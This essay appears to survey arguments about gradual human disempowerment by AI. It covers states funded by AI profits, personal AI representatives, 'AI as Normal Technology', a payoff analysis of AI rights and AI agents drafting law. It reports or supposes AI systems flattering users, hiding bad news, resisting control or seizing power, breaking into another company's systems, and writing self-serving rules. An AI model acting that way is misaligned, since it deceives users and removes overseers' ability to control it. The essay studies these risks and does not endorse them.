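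Kulveit and colleagues have only small examples from culture. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, which became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of instruction can now make other companies' models behave the same way. Machines helped to preserve a pattern that no person designed. But people spread it because they found it entertaining or alarming, so the example doesn't show a culture that needs no human audience.

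### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government collects £80 billion a year from wages and £20 billion from company profits. Years later, AI does most of the work, and the government collects £8 billion from wages and £150 billion from profits. The table shows how this changes the return on education and the power of a strike, if tax revenue falls in proportion to the work people stop doing.

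| | State funded by wages | State funded by AI profits |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | £100 billion | £158 billion |
| Extra tax from a £10 billion school programme | £15 billion | £1.5 billion |
| Revenue lost if half the workforce strikes for a month | £3.3 billion | £0.3 billion |
| That loss as a share of revenue | 3.3 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

In the first state, even a finance minister who cared only about money would fund the school programme, because it earns £5 billion more than it costs. In the second state, the programme loses £8.5 billion, so the same minister would build power stations for data centres instead. The second state is much richer and could easily afford better schools, but its government would have to want to fund them for the citizens' sake.

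David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper and used to lead a team at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He also expects governments to restrict protest, because if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job to go to, they could block roads every day, and a state that allowed this might collapse.

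The closest real cases are rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and that untaxed citizens take less part in politics. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that established institutions can survive a large income from sources other than taxes, though Norway still taxes wages and needs people to run its hospitals and army.

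Voting also protects people who contribute little revenue. Pensioners cost most governments more than they pay in, yet politicians still compete for their votes. But a vote matters only if officials and soldiers respect the result, and Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to take over much of their work. A president who refused to leave office could stay more easily if his guards were drones that followed his orders.

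Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but it would increase the state's power over its citizens. A government that can stop someone's only income has more power over her than any single employer has today. Duvenaud adds that citizens might turn on each other, because a larger payment to one group could mean less for the rest. He concedes that they could also campaign together for larger payments, which seems at least as likely while the economy is growing.

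### Whether people would respond in time

Tom Davidson replies in his critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that a gradual loss of influence would give people time to study what was happening and use AI to help them respond. A sudden takeover by AI, or by people using AI, might succeed before anyone could react. If everyone were losing influence, they would all have a reason to stop it. Davidson therefore thinks much of the work on this problem can wait.

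People may notice that they are losing influence and still be unable to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues expect a company that insists on human decisions to lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that gives up income from AI to fall behind its rivals. Duvenaud expects most goods and services to become cheaper and better, perhaps for a long time, before land or energy becomes so scarce that people have to compete with machines for it. Voters seldom demand that a government reverse falling prices, so they may not push for change during that period.

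People may also become less able to respond as evidence of the problem becomes clearer. In the example above, a month-long strike costs the AI-funded state a tenth of what it cost the wage-funded state. Workers who wait until the problem is obvious will already have lost most of their bargaining power.

One answer is to pass laws now that take effect later. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, as well as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A legislature could tie a law to such a measure, for example by giving every citizen stock in AI companies if labour's share of GDP fell below, say, 45 per cent. A later government could repeal the law, but taking away a promised benefit is usually harder than never granting it.

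### Whether loyal machines would be enough

Davidson's main objection is that the paper never explains how all people would lose influence if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Someone has to receive the income machines produce, and if machines can't own anything, it goes to their owners. If machines earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

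He also doubts that competition would force owners to give up their property. An owner can let AI agents run her business without consulting her and still own it. As long as people have the money, machines will have to produce things people want, including films and news.

Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence this way. He expects power to pass to those who own capital and run the leading governments and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people at the top. He can't see how they would then lose it if their AI systems were honest with them. The systems would warn them of the danger, and a group that small, whose members deal with each other repeatedly, should be able to agree on limits. He guesses that everyone losing influence despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

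Duvenaud answers that owners could become figureheads, like kings who once had absolute power and now open parliaments. But he told Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small income from what they own. Davidson's argument is stronger on this point, although ownership protects people less if they can't tell what their companies are doing.

Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the argument he was criticising. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they flatter users and play down bad news because customers prefer that. People gradually come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own aims. The few who object use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks.

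This scenario requires AI to remain slightly unfaithful to its users for decades. Davidson doubts that it would, because companies would have millions of AI researchers working on the problem. Current research agents are good at correcting faults that a test can score. But nobody has a test for whether an assistant's advice improved someone's life over ten years, so this kind of fault might be among the last that AI researchers fix.

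He also objects to treating every decision that people hand over as a loss of influence, because a well-behaved AI system might carry out a person's wishes better than she could and so give her more influence. This is right as long as she can replace the system when it stops serving her. But a person with no property and no useful work may have no such system acting for her, and it will make little practical difference to her whether machines or forty billionaires make the decisions.

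### Personal AI representatives

One way to protect people who own no property is to give everyone an AI system that argues and negotiates for them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates, but one of these researchers later explained in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* why he thinks the delegates won't be enough.

Companies and governments will have AI representatives too, and can pay for better ones. Companies now rely on human brains, so a person who sues one may still outwit its best lawyer on the case. If both sides use AI, the company can buy more computing power. According to the post, companies may also gain more from this change than people do, because a company now has to spread its thinking across many employees, which loses information and slows decisions, and because a company is probably easier to move onto software than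 a person.

Companies can also spread the cost of preparation over many claims. Suppose the insurer of the flooded kitchen spends $100,000 working out how to argue down flood claims and uses the result on 100,000 customers, which costs it $1 per customer. A customer whose representative wanted to prepare equally well would have to spend $100,000 to defend a claim of £6,000. If all the customers shared the cost, each would also pay $1, so their ability to match the insurer's preparation depends largely on whether their representatives can work together.

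According to the post, companies' systems will probably find it easier to coordinate because they share a single goal, while individuals want different things. A reader replied that representatives with similar values could coordinate far better than human negotiators do. Flood victims should be able to cooperate against an insurer because they all want fair payments, but voters who disagree about taxes would find it harder to cooperate.

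Another reader suggested that the government give each citizen an equally capable representative, and that these representatives debate in a huge assembly with fixed rules. This would remove the advantage of wealth inside the assembly, but companies could still use better systems to influence what citizens told their representatives to pursue.

The post concludes that people also need something like a state that aims to strengthen its citizens. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that states may stop serving people once states no longer need them. Representatives might help by watching the state on citizens' behalf, so the two protections could support each other for a while.

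There is little evidence about how much a weaker representative would lose in practice. The author's research group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of different strength, but ran out of money and cut the work back to almost nothing.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that machines will replace people's participation as quickly or completely as these arguments assume. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took time to spread. They also distinguish between inventing a method, making a product and getting people to use it. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Individuals then use the editor to create simple apps, and people change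 how they work only later. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's wide use lags decades behind its capabilities, because organisations and regulators have to adapt.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, notes that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. But such a delay can end suddenly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, the use of reasoning models rose dramatically, although users had learned nothing new. Air traffic control is a better example of slow adoption, since it still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century and nobody can modernise it with a software update.

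Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI system that plans battles better than any general has little power if it can't give orders or spend money. These limits lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time controlling AI by setting its tasks, monitoring it and restricting what it can access. Cranes changed manual work in a similar way, since workers now operate a machine instead of lifting loads themselves. If they are right, institutions will still need people, and the argument for gradual disempowerment fails at its third step, in which AI replaces most human participation.

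Employers may not keep paying people to oversee AI. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code as AI wrote more of it, and AI systems took over much of the reviewing. Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their follow-up that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard, even without ensuring it has the right goals. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems, which suggests that control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, although OpenAI could still shut down its training service.

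Kapoor and Narayanan partly recognise this in their more recent work. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they want developers to measure AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Unreliable agents should spread more slowly, as the two researchers predicted, but these agents also need closer supervision.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes a testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments count against the persuasion part, since an AI system increased donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did. But the sacrifice was very small, about 20 pence of a £1 bonus, so the prediction may still hold where people have more to lose.

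Several critics dislike the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the systems Narayanan and Kapoor foresee would be close to AGI, which is hardly normal. Thompson points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed AI was boring or unimportant. They concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *AI is not normal technology*, published about a year after their essay, suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that isn't evidence against the view.

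AI that designs better AI raises a more serious doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has almost doubled in speed, mainly because of AI, which would be a step in that direction. But people still make the most important contributions to that research, and faster research does not by itself make a hospital or a ministry change its procedures faster.

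Slow adoption wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. But slow adoption would give people more time to change the law while employers and governments still need them.

### Rights that make peace pay

Narayanan and Kapoor hope to keep AI systems under control. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein ask what would happen if AI systems had their own goals and were strong enough to resist control. The table shows the prisoner's dilemma they describe. The payoffs are illustrative, with people's listed first and the AI systems' second. People attack by switching the systems off or changing their goals, and the systems attack by taking control away from people.

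| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people keep the peace, the AI systems get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by leaving them alone. If people attack, the systems get 1 by attacking too and 0 otherwise. Attacking is better for the systems in both cases, and people face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if neither had attacked.

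A promise of peace between humans and AI systems doesn't help, because no court could punish whichever side won a war. Small commercial deals are easier to enforce. With the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, an AI system could sue a customer who didn't pay and keep what it earned, so it would lose a continuing income from trade if it went to war.

Suppose trade adds 3 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, which raises it to 6. An AI system that expects peace now does better by keeping it, since attacking would earn it only 5. But one that expects an attack should still fight. If *p* is the probability that people will keep the peace, the system should keep it too only if

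6*p* > 5*p* + (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above one half. If trade were worth twice as much and peace paid 9, a probability above one fifth would be enough. Rights can thus make peace worth choosing, but each side still has to trust the other to some extent.

The same rights could speed up people's loss of influence, since Davidson's argument that owners will keep their economic power depends partly on machines owning nothing. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents with broad rights might use their legal status to become powerful and then shape the law in their favour, as corporations did.

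Trade could also fund a later attack. If AI systems used their earnings to become stronger, their payoff from a surprise attack might rise from 5 to 7, which is more than the 6 they would get from peace. Taxing their earnings would slow this down but would also make peace less attractive. A tax that took half of their gains from trade would reduce their payoff from peace to 4.5, less than the 5 they could get by attacking. There may be no tax rate that keeps both dangers small.

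The proposal therefore makes most sense if AI systems will soon be able to resist people regardless of the law. If people can keep control without offering rights, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, granting them would needlessly create a rival. Rights are much harder to withdraw than to grant, and nobody needs to decide this yet.

### AI agents that help to write the law

AI agents can influence the law without having any rights. A city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do this nationally. Kolt adds that some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. Legislators and judges still have formal authority, but whoever writes the first draft influences which exceptions they consider.

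An AI agent that drafts rules for AI agents has a conflict of interest. In Kolt's example, an agent writes lenient cryptocurrency rules because they make its own online transactions easier. In a milder case that has already happened, Anthropic invited several Claude models to help write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. It lists them as authors and says that they often wrote the first draft. Five employees were also authors, and the document is a company policy, so this is at most a small precedent for lawmaking.

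Kolt suggests that the law could require documents such as Claude's constitution to put more weight on obeying the law. Obeying the law is not one of the absolute rules in Claude's constitution. Such a requirement would help prevent fraud or theft, but an agent that obeys the law more strictly also has more to gain from changing it.

Most AI agents will probably run on a handful of models. If a legislator, a prosecutor and a judge all rely on the same one, a mistake in a statute could go unnoticed through the indictment and the verdict. Courts are supposed to check the other branches of government, and they can't do this well if they miss the same mistakes.

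Machines might also write laws that people can't follow. They could change the rules faster than anyone can read them, or set standards of care that only a machine can meet. If AI systems routinely check a building for ten thousand hazards, a court might call a shopkeeper negligent for missing one. People have often changed unjust laws by breaking them openly, and Kolt fears that if machines detected every offence, protesters would be punished before they could make their case.

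This poses a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on limits outside AI systems to restrain those systems' power. A licensing or liability rule is no longer an outside limit if AI systems help write it.

Judges step aside from cases in which they have a stake, and a legislature could similarly bar AI systems from drafting rules about AI. A ban would be hard to enforce, because a legislator's assistant can consult a chatbot in private, and it would stop officials from using AI to look for loopholes. Requiring officials to publish which system they used and which passages it wrote would be more practical, and would show opponents of a bill which clauses to read most carefully.
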